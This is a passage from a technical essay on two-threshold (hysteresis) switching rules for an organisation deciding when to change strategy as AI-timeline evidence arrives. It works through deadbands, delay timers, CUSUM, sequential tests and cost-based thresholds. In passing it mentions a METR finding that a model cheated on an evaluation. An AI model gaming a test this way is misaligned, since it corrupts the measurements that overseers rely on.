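A gap of 8 points, two standard deviations, is the best of these. It halves the time on the wrong plan and cuts the number of switches from 22 to 7, close to the 5 that a perfectly informed organisation would make. The 60/40 rule almost never makes a false switch, but it takes more than two years to respond to a real change and leaves the organisation on the wrong plan for over twice as long as a single threshold would. Its threshold for switching on is 5 points above the signal's average when timelines are short,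 so it switches on only when noise pushes a reading that high. If the signal averaged 35 when timelines were long and 65 when they were short, the rule would leave the organisation on the wrong plan only 0.6 per cent of the time.

For errors of up to 8 points, the bounded-noise result requires a gap of more than 16 points. A gap of about that size would have a serious drawback here, because thresholds of 58 and 42 would leave the organisation on the wrong plan 13 per cent of the time.

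Naghoosi's simulations also suggest moving both thresholds. In one, readings averaged 2 in normal operation and 5 during a fault, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The best on threshold was 3.5 with no deadband and about 4 with a deadband of 25 per cent, which puts the off threshold at 3. The midpoint stayed at 3.5, halfway between the two averages. When the on threshold was fixed below 3.2, it was best to have no deadband.

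### Waiting for several readings

A delay timer deals with freak readings directly. The alarm turns on only after n readings in a row above the on threshold, and turns off only after m in a row below the off threshold. Adnan extends the chain by adding a state for each step of the count, which gives

false-alarm rate = A × p1ⁿ / (A × p1ⁿ + B × p2ᵐ)

where A is 1 + p2 + … + p2ᵐ⁻¹ and B is 1 + p1 + … + p1ⁿ⁻¹. With n and m both equal to 1, this is the earlier formula again.

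The next table uses standard normal noise around a true value of 0. The last column gives the average delay after the true value jumps to 3.

| Turns on after | Turns off after | False switches to "on" per 1,000 readings | Time wrongly on | Average delay (readings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 reading above 2 | 1 reading below 2 | 22 | 2.3% | 0.2 |
| 1 reading above 2 | 1 reading below −1 | 20 | 12.5% | 0.2 |
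| 1 reading above 2 | 3 in a row below 2 | 21 | 6.7% | 0.2 |
| 2 in a row above 2 | 1 reading below 2 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 1.6 |
| 3 in a row above 2 | 1 reading below 2 | 0.01 | 0.001% | 3.3 |

Requiring three readings in a row makes false switches about 2,000 times rarer than under either of the rules that turn on after one reading and off after one. A single threshold could match this only if raised to about 4.2, and it would then take about eight readings to detect the jump instead of three. A timer on switching off instead keeps the alarm on for longer after every false switch, much as a lower off threshold does.

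For an organisation with quarterly readings, an average delay of 3.3 readings is about ten months. Plants can use timers because they take readings every few seconds. In the two-regime example, where the noise contains no unusual spikes, a timer is a poor choice. Requiring two readings in a row past a single threshold at 50 would leave the organisation on the wrong plan 7.7 per cent of the time, compared with 4.9 per cent for the 54/46 gap. Adding the two-reading requirement to that gap would raise the 4.9 per cent to 13 per cent.

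The false-switch figures also assume that readings are independent, which Adnan does throughout and admits is restrictive. On that assumption, the three-reading rule makes one false switch in about 87,000 readings, or 22,000 years of quarterly forecasts, which is not believable. Forecasters may, for example, rely on the same flawed report from one reading to the next. If a reading above the threshold gives the next one a 50 per cent chance of being above it too, the chance that three given consecutive readings are all above the threshold is 0.023 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about one in 176, instead of one in 85,000. Each extra reading then only halves the risk, and if the error never goes away, extra readings don't reduce the risk at all.

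Taking readings more often speeds up a timer but worsens this problem, because forecasts made a month apart share more of their errors than forecasts made a year apart.

Smoothing makes neighbouring averages correlated even when the raw readings are not, because the averages share most of their readings. Suppose the true value is 50 and every reading matches it except one freak reading of 80. The three-quarter average is then 60 for three quarters in a row. If the on threshold is 58, that single bad reading satisfies a rule meant to require three. An organisation that wants to use both smoothing and a timer should apply the timer to the raw readings.

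A strict timer also has the practical weakness that one low reading resets the count. Adnan studies a looser version that acts when a set number of the last n readings have passed the threshold, even if they aren't consecutive. Factories have used such rules since 1956, when the Western Electric Company published tests for spotting trouble in a production process. They flag one reading more than three standard deviations from the average, two out of three more than two away, four out of five more than one away, or eight in a row on the same side. With the on threshold at 2 and independent noise, the chance that at least two of any three readings are above it is about one in 650. For a quarterly signal, "two of the last three" is a reasonable compromise because it ignores an isolated spike without restarting the count after every dip.

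### The alarm standards' default settings

Engineers often start from default values. Naghoosi lists those that the ISA and EEMUA alarm standards recommended at the time of the thesis.

| Measurement | Deadband | Delay before turning on or off |
|---|---|---|
| Flow rate | 5% | 15 seconds |
| Liquid level | 5% | 60 seconds |
| Pressure | 2% | 15 seconds |
| Temperature | 1% | 60 seconds |

Plants usually state the deadband as a percentage of the measurement's normal operating range. Naghoosi warns that no default is always best, because each measurement has its own noise, and recommends studying the measurement's past readings before choosing a deadband.

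The numbers don't carry over to forecasts. On a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, a 5 per cent deadband would be 5 points wide, little more than one standard deviation of the noisy forecaster's errors. A plant that takes one reading a second gets 60 readings during a one-minute delay, but 60 quarterly readings would take 15 years. An organisation can copy the practice of setting the deadband and the delay separately for each signal, but it has to estimate the values from its own records.

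### Switching among several controllers

So far the rule has compared one signal with fixed thresholds. Some machines have several controllers, which are programs that steer the machine in different ways. In supervisory control, a separate program called the supervisor scores every controller and selects which one steers the machine.

Bertaska and von Ellenrieder (2017), in *Supervisory Switching Control of an Unmanned Surface Vehicle*, built a supervisor for a 4.9-metre robotic boat with three controllers, one for travelling, one for holding position and one for reversing. The supervisor repeatedly simulates a short stretch of the future under each controller and adds up the squared errors in position and heading. It combines this total with the controller's earlier totals, giving less weight to older ones. The controller with the lowest score is the best candidate, but it takes over only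 if

(1 + h) × its score ≤ the current controller's score

where h is a positive number chosen in advance. With h = 0.25, a rival's score must be at least 20 per cent lower than the current controller's. Without the margin, two controllers with nearly equal scores could take turns several times a second.

On a lake in Florida, the boat had to hold its position, travel 80 metres, hold its position again, return and stop. Averaged over about four runs, its total squared position error was 9 per cent lower with the supervisor than with the best single controller, and its heading error was 59 per cent lower. Bertaska and von Ellenrieder didn't run the supervisor without the margin, so the results are evidence for switching among controllers, not for the margin itself.

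With two controllers, the margin amounts to a two-threshold rule on the ratio of controller A's score to controller B's. The supervisor switches from A to B when this ratio rises to 1 + h and back when it falls to 1/(1 + h). For h = 0.25, the thresholds are 1.25 and 0.8. The bounded-noise result also applies here, so errors that multiply or divide the ratio by at most f can't cause a switch and its reversal on their own as long as 1 + h is larger than f.

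A funder could use the same method to choose among three or four plans, which a single probability with two thresholds can't do. Each plan's score might be its expected shortfall against the funder's goals. With a margin of 0.25, a current plan scoring 10 would stay in place against a rival scoring 8.5, because 1.25 × 8.5 is 10.6, but a rival scoring 8 would replace it. The boat's supervisor can simulate a controller that isn't in use, but a funder can only guess roughly how an untried plan would have done. Those guesses add noise to the scores, so the margin has to be wider.

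### Minimum stays

Another way to prevent rapid switching is to forbid it for a set time after each switch. Control engineers have a reason to require this wait even when measurements are free of noise. Switching among controllers that each work well alone can still make a machine unstable, as Efimov, Panteley and Loría explain in *Robust output stabilization* (2009). Each controller needs time to settle, and a machine that switches too soon may never reach the steady behaviour that any one of them would have produced.

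Efimov and colleagues also define a looser version, the average dwell time, which limits the number of switches in any period of length T:

number of switches ≤ N₀ + T/τ

Here τ is the average time between switches and N₀ is a small allowance. With N₀ = 1 and no two switches less than τ apart, this is an ordinary minimum stay. With N₀ = 2, an organisation could switch and immediately switch back, but it couldn't keep doing so.

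The bounded-noise result has this form. If the true value moves by at most r per period, its total movement over time T is at most r × T, so N₀ is 1 and τ is (G − 2e)/r. In the example with thresholds of 60 and 35, the gap guarantees a stay of three quarters, so a shorter minimum stay would have no effect.

A rule with a margin or gap can respond at the next reading if the evidence moves far enough, but a rule with a minimum stay can't respond until a fixed time has passed, however strong the evidence is. One of Efimov and colleagues' supervisors checks the machine's output only when the stay is over, and by then the output may have crossed several ranges, each suited to a different controller. However, a minimum stay limits the number of switches regardless of the noise, while a gap offers a guarantee only if the errors have a limit.

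A minimum stay does little to improve decisions about when to switch. On the first section's eight quarterly readings, an organisation with a single threshold at 50 and a minimum stay of four quarters would start the short-horizon plan in the second quarter and end it in the sixth. It would switch twice instead of six times, but both switches would still be responses to noise.

A minimum stay can also prolong a mistaken switch. With standard normal noise and a single threshold at 2, a minimum stay of eight readings raises the share of time the rule is wrongly on from 2.3 to 13.6 per cent, which is slightly worse than lowering the off threshold to −1. If readings are quarterly, the same stay lasts two years, as long as the whole short-horizon plan.

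### Matching the remedy to the error

A gap between the thresholds is the best remedy for small errors that differ from quarter to quarter. The gap should be wider than most of these errors, but both thresholds should lie between the signal's average when timelines are long and its average when they are short. If those two averages are too close together to fit such a gap, the organisation should look for a better signal.

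A two-threshold rule needs a delay timer to handle rare freak readings, because no practical gap is wide enough to absorb them. But a second reading isn't always an independent check. After METR's result for the model that cheated, a second reading would have helped only if it came from a model that didn't cheat or from a different test. A second model scored in the same way could repeat the error.

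Timers and averages don't protect against errors that last for years. To guard against these errors, the gap has to be more than twice the largest error the organisation considers plausible, which will often make the rule too slow. Adding a second signal with different weaknesses is usually more practical. The organisation could require both signals to pass their "on" thresholds before it starts the short-horizon plan.

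A minimum stay suits an organisation that trusts its readings but would find frequent reorganisation too disruptive. The stay should last no longer than a new plan needs to produce something useful, and the rule should allow an earlier switch when a reading is far beyond the opposite threshold.

All of these remedies count each reading only as above or below a line. A signal that stays slightly high for two years may never cross the on threshold, even though its eight readings together may be strong evidence. Adding up the evidence from every reading takes these small excesses into account.

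## Testing for a change with likelihood ratios

In a sequential test, an observer takes readings one at a time and stops as soon as the combined evidence is strong enough. If the readings are independent, the observer can multiply their likelihood ratios, so many weak readings may together provide strong evidence.

### Wald's sequential test

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), a method for deciding between two hypotheses. Suppose AI capability, measured for example by the length of task a model can complete, doubles either every seven months (the slow case) or every four (the fast case). These rates are close to METR's doubling times for models since 2019 and since 2023. In a quarter, capability grows by 3/7, or 0.43, doublings in the slow case and by 3/4, or 0.75, in the fast case. Suppose also that an organisation measures this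 growth every quarter, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings.

It is easier to add than to multiply, so Wald's test uses the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For a growth reading x, this is

log likelihood ratio = (0.75 − 0.43)/0.5² × (x − 0.59) = 1.29 × (x − 0.59)

where 0.59 is halfway between the two growth rates. A reading of 1.0 doublings adds 0.53 to the running total, and a reading of 0.4 subtracts 0.24. The total starts at zero. If it reaches an upper limit, the organisation concludes that growth is fast, and if it reaches a lower limit, that growth is slow. Until then it waits for another reading.

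The limits depend on two error rates that the organisation chooses in advance. Let α be the chance of concluding "fast" when growth is slow, which would lead to a false switch, and let β be the chance of concluding "slow" when growth is fast. Any series of readings that ends at an upper limit of log A is at least A times as probable in the fast case as in the slow one. Adding up all such series, the chance of ending there is at least A times as large in the fast case. That chance is 1 − β in the fast case and α in the slow one, so A can be at most (1 − β)/α. Wald used this value, and the matching one for the lower limit:

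upper limit = log[(1 − β)/α], lower limit = log[β/(1 − α)]

With both error rates at 5 per cent, the test stops when the likelihood ratio reaches 19 or 1/19, which are 2.94 and −2.94 as natural logarithms.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates as low as the SPRT's needs fewer readings on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The theorem requires each hypothesis to specify the full probability distribution of the readings, and the readings to be independent and identically distributed under both. It does not cover how long the test takes if neither hypothesis is true.

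Wald's two limits resemble on and off thresholds, but the test ends when the total reaches either limit. Between the limits the organisation has reached no conclusion, whereas between on and off thresholds it keeps following its current plan. The SPRT also assumes that one hypothesis has been true all along, so it has no provision for changing back.

The limits show how much evidence a threshold requires. From even odds, a likelihood ratio of 19 gives a posterior probability of 95 per cent, while the on threshold of 60 per cent in the running example requires a ratio of only 1.5. An SPRT that stopped at 60 or 40 per cent would be wrong about 40 per cent of the time.

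### How long the test takes

The average length of the test is roughly the average final total divided by the average amount each reading adds. In the fast case, the total ends near 2.94 with probability 95 per cent and near −2.94 with probability 5 per cent, an average of 2.65. Each reading adds an average of (0.75 − 0.43)²/(2 × 0.5²), or 0.207, so the test takes 2.65/0.207, or about 13 quarters, on average. With a standard deviation of 0.25, each reading adds four times as much and the test takes about 3 quarters.

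| Both error rates | Quarters needed, noise 0.25 | Quarters needed, noise 0.5 | Quarters needed, noise 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 8.5 | 34 |
| 5% | 3.2 | 12.8 | 51 |
| 1% | 5.4 | 21.8 | 87 |

Reducing measurement noise shortens the test much more than accepting higher error rates does. Halving the noise cuts the test's length by three quarters, while doubling the error rates from 5 to 10 per cent cuts it by only a third.

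These figures are slightly too low because the total usually jumps past a limit instead of landing on it. With noise of 0.5, this overshoot raises the average from 13 quarters to about 15 and lowers the actual error rates from 5 per cent to about 3.5. The mathematician Gary Lorden found a general bound on overshoot in 1970. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a survey of his work, explains this bound, which implies that the average here is no more than about 22 quarters.

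A conventional test, which fixes the number of readings in advance, would need 27 quarters for the same 5 per cent error rates, so the SPRT takes about half as long. But 13 quarters is still more than three years, and the short-horizon plan consists of work that produces results within two. In the fast case, capability would double nearly ten times over those 13 quarters, an increase of about 800 times. The test has only about a one in four chance of reaching its upper limit within two years, so even if it is well calibrated and the organisation runs it correctly, the right answer could come too late to use.

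Minimising the average delay may therefore be the wrong goal. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) considers changes that last for a limited time, where detecting a change late may be as bad as missing it. A more useful measure in that situation is the probability that the rule detects the change before a deadline. An organisation with a two-year deadline can raise this probability by accepting higher error rates. How high those rates should be depends on how much it would lose by switching.

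The wait can be longer still if the truth lies between the hypotheses. If capability doubles every 5.1 months, the readings favour neither hypothesis on average, so the total moves up and down until it reaches a limit by chance. This takes about 27 quarters, as long as the conventional test. Bartroff and Tartakovsky warn that the SPRT can be much slower than a conventional test in such cases. Lorden's remedy, the 2-SPRT, compares each hypothesis with a third one halfway between them. Its limits move closer together as readings accumulate, so the test must eventually end, though in this example it could take up to 45 quarters. A wrong answer would do little harm if both plans are about equally good at that growth rate. Statisticians call the range of growth rates where this is true an indifference zone, and they don't count either decision within it as an error.

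The 13-quarter figure also depends on what causes the noise. If progress itself is uneven, with several strong models in one quarter and none in the next, the errors in quarterly growth may be roughly independent, as the test assumes. But if the noise comes from measuring the level of capability, an estimate that is too high raises one growth reading and lowers the next, so most of the error cancels over time. With independent errors of 0.35 doublings in each level, a growth reading still has noise of 0.5, but comparing the first level with the last would separate the two cases in six quarters. An organisation should therefore find out which kind of noise it has before rejecting a test as too slow.

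### A change at an unknown date

The SPRT suits an organisation that wants to know which growth rate has applied since the test began. If growth is slow for several years and then speeds up, the early readings pull the total down, and later ones first have to undo them. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page solved this problem with the CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". If z is the log likelihood ratio of the latest reading, the rule is

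new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + z)

and the organisation raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold H. Resetting the total at zero discards evidence that growth was slow in the past, which isn't evidence about whether it has just changed.

A CUSUM that runs for long enough will eventually give a false alarm, so statisticians measure the average time to a false alarm, rather than the probability of one, when nothing has changed. The next table compares this time with the average detection delay, using a standard approximation for bell-curve noise. The calculations include the reading that triggers the alarm and start with the total at zero.

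| Average time to a false alarm | Detection delay, noise 0.25 | Detection delay, noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.2 quarters | 7.5 quarters |
| 25 years | 4.2 quarters | 10.9 quarters |
| 100 years | 5.8 quarters | 16.9 quarters |

Making false alarms ten times rarer roughly doubles the delay in detecting a real change. An average of ten years between false alarms may be sensible for an organisation that expects to revise its whole strategy within a decade anyway. Since this is only an average, a false alarm in the third year wouldn't be unusual.

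In 1971 Lorden proposed judging such rules by their worst-case delay, meaning the average delay for the least favourable date of change and the least favourable readings before it. For a CUSUM, those readings are the ones that leave the total at zero, so the table's delays are already worst cases. Lorden showed that, among all rules with at least a given average time to a false alarm, the CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the shortest possible as false alarms become rarer. Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly the shortest possible, however rare or frequent false alarms are.

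Xie and colleagues call Lorden's measure pessimistic because it is based on the worst possible readings before the change. Pollak's alternative uses the worst date of change but averages over the earlier readings. Both results also require the organisation to know the distribution of readings before and after the change. When readings depend on one another, the results in *Quickest Change Detection* hold only in the limit of very rare false alarms. An organisation that reads its signal four times a year is far from that limit.

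### Two CUSUMs that can switch back

A CUSUM that detects faster growth only signals when to start the short-horizon plan. To know when to switch back, the organisation needs a second CUSUM that detects slower growth by adding −z instead of z. The organisation runs the first CUSUM while it is on the long-horizon plan. After an alarm, it switches to the short-horizon plan and starts the second CUSUM from zero.

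The following readings are invented. With noise of 0.25 and a threshold of 2.1, false alarms are about ten years apart. Growth becomes fast in quarter 5 and slow again in quarter 9.

| Quarter | Growth (doublings) | Log likelihood ratio, z | Total with no reset | CUSUM in use | Plan after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.46 | −0.46 | up: 0 | long-horizon |
| 2 | 0.3 | −1.49 | −1.95 | up: 0 | long-horizon |
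| 3 | 0.7 | 0.57 | −1.38 | up: 0.57 | long-horizon |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.97 | −2.35 | up: 0 | long-horizon |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.08 | −1.27 | up: 1.08 | long-horizon |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.06 | −1.21 | up: 1.14 | long-horizon |
| 7 | 0.9 | 1.60 | 0.39 | up: 2.74 | short-horizon |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.96 | down: 0 | short-horizon |
| 9 | 0.5 | −0.46 | 0.50 | down: 0.46 | short-horizon |
| 10 | 0.3 | −1.49 | −0.99 | down: 1.95 | short-horizon |
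| 11 | 0.4 | −0.97 | −1.97 | down: 2.92 | long-horizon |

The organisation responds to each change on the third reading. Without the reset, the total never passes 0.96, because the first four quarters count against the later evidence. The rule also counts quarter 6, although a simple threshold at 0.75 would have treated its reading of 0.6 as a return to slow growth.

Lau and Gandy (2012), in *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts*, studied a version that never restarts. They had in mind hospitals, which nobody can repair and reset like a machine when their performance seems to have got worse. Their total can't fall below zero or rise above a cap h:

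new total = old total + z, kept between 0 and h

Without the cap, a long period of fast growth would build up a very high total, and evidence of a slowdown would take years to bring it down. Lau and Gandy don't assume which state comes first, so they start one total at zero and another at the cap. Both totals follow the same rule, so once they are equal, they stay equal.

After that, the method is a two-threshold rule applied to accumulated evidence. In one of Lau and Gandy's examples, the cap is 6 and each direction needs 5 units of evidence. The rule signals the changed state when the total is at least 5 and the normal state when it is at most 6 − 5 = 1. Between 1 and 5, a range they call a signal gap, it signals neither. An organisation that keeps its current plan in the gap has an on threshold of 5 and an off threshold of 1. Raising the cap to 8 moves the off threshold to 3, and raising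 it to 10 makes both thresholds 5.

Lau and Gandy prove that their pair of totals gives the shortest worst-case delay in both directions for given average times to a false signal. Like Moustakides' theorem, their proof requires independent readings with a known distribution in each state. They also ran 10,000 simulations with caps of 6, 8 and 10. The single threshold produced the most correct signals and the most false ones, and a wider gap reduced both. When a signal required 5 units of evidence and the two states' average readings differed by one standard deviation, false signals came about 930 readings apart. At one reading a quarter, that is more than 230 years, so an organisation should require less evidence.

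A Bayesian version of the problem leads to a similar rule. Gapeev (2010), in *Two switching multiple disorder problems for Brownian motions*, assumes that the world switches back and forth between two states at a known average rate, and that an observer continuously updates the posterior probability that it is in one of them. The rule that minimises the combined loss from false alarms and delays signals a change to that state when the probability rises to an upper limit, and a change back when it falls to a lower one. This is the closest the theory comes to justifying the two-threshold rule in the running example.

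Gapeev's observer must also allow for possible changes since the last reading. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a switch each quarter, a probability of 90 per cent becomes 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 86 per cent, before any new evidence arrives. This adjustment moves the probability towards 50 per cent each quarter, which prevents old evidence from making the observer too certain to notice a change, much as the cap does for Lau and Gandy.

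### Checking the evidence at any time

Staff at a safety organisation will look at their evidence more than once a quarter. They may check it after a major release or before a board meeting, and decide on the spot whether they have seen enough. Conventional tests aren't designed for this. Even if someone only repeats a 5 per cent test each quarter as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false positive keeps rising.

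An e-value avoids this problem. It is a number that is never negative and that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. It can be understood as the money held by a gambler who starts with £1 and makes a series of bets against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to make money, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching £20 is therefore evidence against the hypothesis. Because the bound covers every future moment, the organisation can check its evidence as often as it likes and stop at any time.

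The likelihood ratio is an e-value for testing the slow case. If growth is slow, each possible reading x occurs with probability slow(x) and multiplies the ratio by fast(x)/slow(x). The average multiplier is therefore the sum of fast(x) over all readings, which is 1.

*Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) uses this to fix a weakness in the SPRT. Wald's limits of 19 and 1/19 guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than 10 per cent, so one of them could be slightly above 5 per cent. Limits of 20 and 1/20 keep both rates at or below 5 per cent, but overshoot leaves the true rates below that level, so the test takes longer than it needs to.

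Because evidence beyond the limit has no effect on the decision, Fischer and Ramdas cut the running ratio off at exactly 20. This lowers its average below 1, so they multiply the next likelihood ratio by the largest number that brings the average back to 1. In the 13-quarter example, an organisation whose running ratio had reached 10 could multiply the next quarter's ratio by about 1.08. The boosted test never stops later than the one with limits of 20 and 1/20, and it keeps both guarantees. It also needed fewer readings than Wald's version in all of their simulations. But the gain is small until the running ratio nears a limit, so boosting would not make a three-year test fast enough for a two-year plan.

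E-values can also detect changes at an unknown date. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, start a new series of bets at every reading, in case the change has just happened, and add up the winnings. The resulting e-detector doesn't need a full probability model. For instance, the organisation might assume only that slow growth averages at most 0.43 doublings in any quarter, whatever came before, and that no reading is below −1. It can then compute

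new total = (old total + 1) × [1 + 0.7 × (x − 0.43)]

and raise an alarm at 40. The factor 0.7 is the largest that keeps the bracket from going negative when x is −1. While growth is slow, the total rises by at most 1 a quarter on average, so the average time to a false alarm is at least 40 quarters. If every reading were exactly 3/7, the total would reach 40 in quarter 40. If every reading were 0.75, the alarm would come in quarter 11. A CUSUM designed for noise of 0.5, with the same ten-year average, would raise it in quarter 9. Two extra quarters is a modest price for not having to know the shape of the noise or assume that errors are independent.

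Shin and colleagues tried their method on the scores of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose results varied so much from season to season that no simple model fitted them. They assumed no margin of victory or defeat would exceed 80 points and looked for a rise in the average margin from −1 or lower to more than 1. They set the method to average at least 1,000 games between false alarms, and it detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, just after LeBron James rejoined the team.

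The best size of bet depends on how fast growth becomes, which nobody knows in advance. An organisation can run several e-detectors with different bets and average them, because the average has the same guarantee against false alarms. The number needed depends on the alarm threshold and on how far apart the old and new distributions are, according to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022). Averaging doesn't guarantee quick detection, and the guarantee against false alarms is also lost if the real slow rate is 0.5 doublings a quarter.

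### Writing down the likelihoods

Likelihood ratios are easy to calculate for growth readings whose errors follow a bell curve. They are much harder to calculate for a quarter's news, since no formula gives how probable that news would be under short timelines and under long ones. Staff have to estimate both probabilities, preferably before the news arrives, because people who already know what happened tend to think it was predictable.

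Staff also have to count the absence of expected news. In the first section's example, a pass on a research test had a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, in favour of short timelines. A failure has a ratio of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. If timelines are long, these average 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.67 = 1, as they should. If staff record each pass but ignore the failures because nothing seemed to happen, the average becomes 1.2 and the total can only rise. With a similar test each quarter, the total would then exceed the limit of 19 after eight passes, which would take five years on average even if timelines are long.

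Counting the same news more than once has a similar effect. If a result has a likelihood ratio of 3 and staff count it once from the company's announcement, again from an outside evaluation of the same model and again from a forecaster's reaction to both, they record a combined ratio of 27. Staff should ask how probable each item is given the ones they have already counted. A reaction that was bound to follow the announcement has a ratio of 1.

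The assumed size of the noise matters just as much. If the organisation assumes noise of 0.25 doublings when the true figure is 0.5, it will give every reading four times the correct weight. The test will still end after about three quarters, as planned, but it will be wrong about 25 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. Nothing in the calculation will reveal the mistake, and the organisation might mistake the quick result for a success.

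Large measurement errors are especially harmful in a model with thin tails, because an extreme reading counts as overwhelming evidence. When METR changed its tasks, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 0.63 doublings. With an assumed noise of 0.25, that jump would add 3.3 to the total, enough to take it from zero past the upper limit. Capping how much a single reading can add would limit this effect. A cap cannot raise a likelihood ratio's average, so the guarantee against a false "fast" result still holds. Shin and colleagues also mention e-detectors that remain valid when an adversary corrupts a fixed fraction of the readings.

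Both models may be wrong even if the noise estimate is right. The total then tends to move towards whichever hypothesis fits the readings less badly. Statisticians measure the misfit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log likelihood ratio of the true distribution to the assumed one. If the true distribution is T,

average change per reading = divergence(T, slow) − divergence(T, fast)

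When both models assume the correct noise, the one whose growth rate is closer to the true rate fits better. Suppose capability doubles every 89 days, as it did in METR's data for models since 2024. Growth is then 1.03 doublings a quarter, far above both assumed rates, and the test would return "fast" after five or six quarters. An organisation that took this result literally would still expect a doubling only every four months. If progress stopped entirely, the test would return "slow" with equal confidence, although seven-month doublings and no growth require different plans.

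Adding hypotheses makes this less likely. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe Lorden's extension of the SPRT, which stops only when one hypothesis fits the data better than every other by a set margin. An organisation could add a halt in progress and a three-month doubling time to its two original hypotheses. It should also check how well the chosen hypothesis predicted the readings, since a likelihood ratio only compares hypotheses with one another.

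Even a correct verdict on growth may not settle the question about timelines. Suppose the organisation thinks growth would be fast with probability 70 per cent if timelines are short and 40 per cent if they are long. Fast growth would have a likelihood ratio of only 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, so knowing for certain that growth is fast would raise the organisation's probability of short timelines from 50 to 64 per cent. A "fast" verdict from a test with 5 per cent error rates would raise it to 62 per cent, just above the on threshold of 60. The test would take an average of 13 quarters or more to reach that verdict.

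## Setting thresholds from the cost of switching

An organisation loses something each time it changes plan, even if it calculates its probabilities perfectly. Whether 60 per cent is a sensible on threshold depends on the size of that loss. If the organisation can estimate the loss, it can work out where its thresholds should be.

### A hidden state and a fixed cost per switch

Muravlev, Urusov and Zhitlukhin (2019), in *Sequential tracking of an unobservable two-state Markov process under Brownian noise*, solved a simple version of this problem. The world is in one of two states, such as short or long timelines, and flips between them at random at a known average rate. An observer can't see the state, but she receives a steady stream of noisy evidence that averages higher in one state than in the other. At every moment she chooses which of two plans to follow. She loses 1 unit for each year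 on the wrong plan and c units for each switch, and later losses count for less.

The rule with the smallest expected loss has two thresholds on the posterior probability. Because the model treats the two states alike, a single number B between 0 and 1 sets both:

on threshold = (1 + B)/2, off threshold = (1 − B)/2

There is no simple formula for B, so Muravlev and colleagues find it by solving a differential equation numerically. In their example, the flip rate, the discount rate and the cost of each switch are all 1/4, and the signal strength is 1. B is then 0.639, so the thresholds are about 82 and 18 per cent.

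Time in this example is in years. The world changes state once every four years on average, and a loss a year from now counts 78 per cent as much as a loss today. A signal strength of 1 means the average quarterly readings in the two states are one standard deviation apart, as in the earlier example of smoothing. The loss from switching plans equals the loss from three months on the wrong plan.

Stock traders face a similar problem when they try to profit from a rising market. Dai, Zhang and Zhu (2010) found in *Trend Following Trading Under a Regime Switching Model* that the best times to buy and sell also depend on two thresholds for the probability that the market is in a rising phase.

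### The value of waiting

An on threshold of 82 per cent seems very cautious when a switch costs only three months. To see how cautious it is, suppose the organisation could switch only once and then had to keep its new plan for ever. Let p be the probability that the new plan is the right one today, and let f be the flip rate. Today's evidence becomes less relevant as time passes, because the world may have flipped since. After t years, the probability that the new plan is right is

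1/2 + (p − 1/2) × e^(−2ft)

The new plan's expected advantage at that time is the probability that it is right minus the probability that it is wrong, or (2p − 1) × e^(−2ft). Adding this up over all future years, with a discount rate of d, gives

value of a permanent switch = (2p − 1)/(2f + d)

In the example, 2f + d is 0.75, so the switch is worth more than its cost of 0.25 years if 2p − 1 is above 0.1875, or p is above 59 per cent. At 82 per cent, a permanent switch would be worth 0.85 years, which is about seven months more than its cost.

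The organisation should wait past 59 per cent because it loses little by waiting at that point. Each month on the slightly worse plan sets it back by the equivalent of less than six days on the wrong one, and new evidence in that month may strengthen the case for switching or remove it. If it switches immediately and the evidence then reverses, it will lose six months in total to the two switches.

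The next table compares four rules in this example. The figures are undiscounted long-run averages, calculated on the assumption that the organisation follows the evidence continuously.

| Thresholds (on / off) | Average time between switches | Lost on the wrong plan (months per year) | Lost to switching (months per year) | Total (months per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 / 41 | 1.3 years | 2.5 | 2.3 | 4.8 |
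| 82 / 18 | 4.8 years | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| 94 / 6 | 8.6 years | 3.6 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| Never switch | – | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |

Waiting for 82 per cent adds about nine days a year on the wrong plan but saves more than seven weeks lost to switching. Too much caution also does less harm here than too much eagerness, since the 94/6 rule loses less than the 59/41 rule.

With quarterly readings, the best thresholds should be a little closer together to allow for overshoot. The model also includes no deadlines, whereas the short-horizon plan has to produce results within two years.

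### How the thresholds depend on the cost

Muravlev and colleagues' equations give the best thresholds for other switching costs too. The table keeps everything else in their example the same.

| Cost of a switch (time on the wrong plan) | Break-even for a permanent switch | Best thresholds (on / off) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50 / 50 |
| 1 week | 51% | 65 / 35 |
| 1 month | 53% | 73 / 27 |
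| 3 months | 59% | 82 / 18 |
| 6 months | 69% | 88 / 12 |
| 12 months | 88% | 95 / 5 |
| 16 months or more | – | never switch |

Even a switching cost of one week opens a gap of 30 percentage points. When the cost is small, B is roughly the cube root of 1.5 × c × (signal strength)², so cutting the cost to an eighth only halves the gap. In *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis*, the economist Dixit (1991) similarly used approximate formulas to explain why hysteresis matters even when the cost of reversing a decision is small.

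The running example's thresholds of 60 and 40 per cent would be best if a switch set the organisation back only as much as two days on the wrong plan, but most reorganisations set it back more. An organisation that uses thresholds this close together is assuming either that switching causes almost no disruption or that its evidence is much noisier than in this example.

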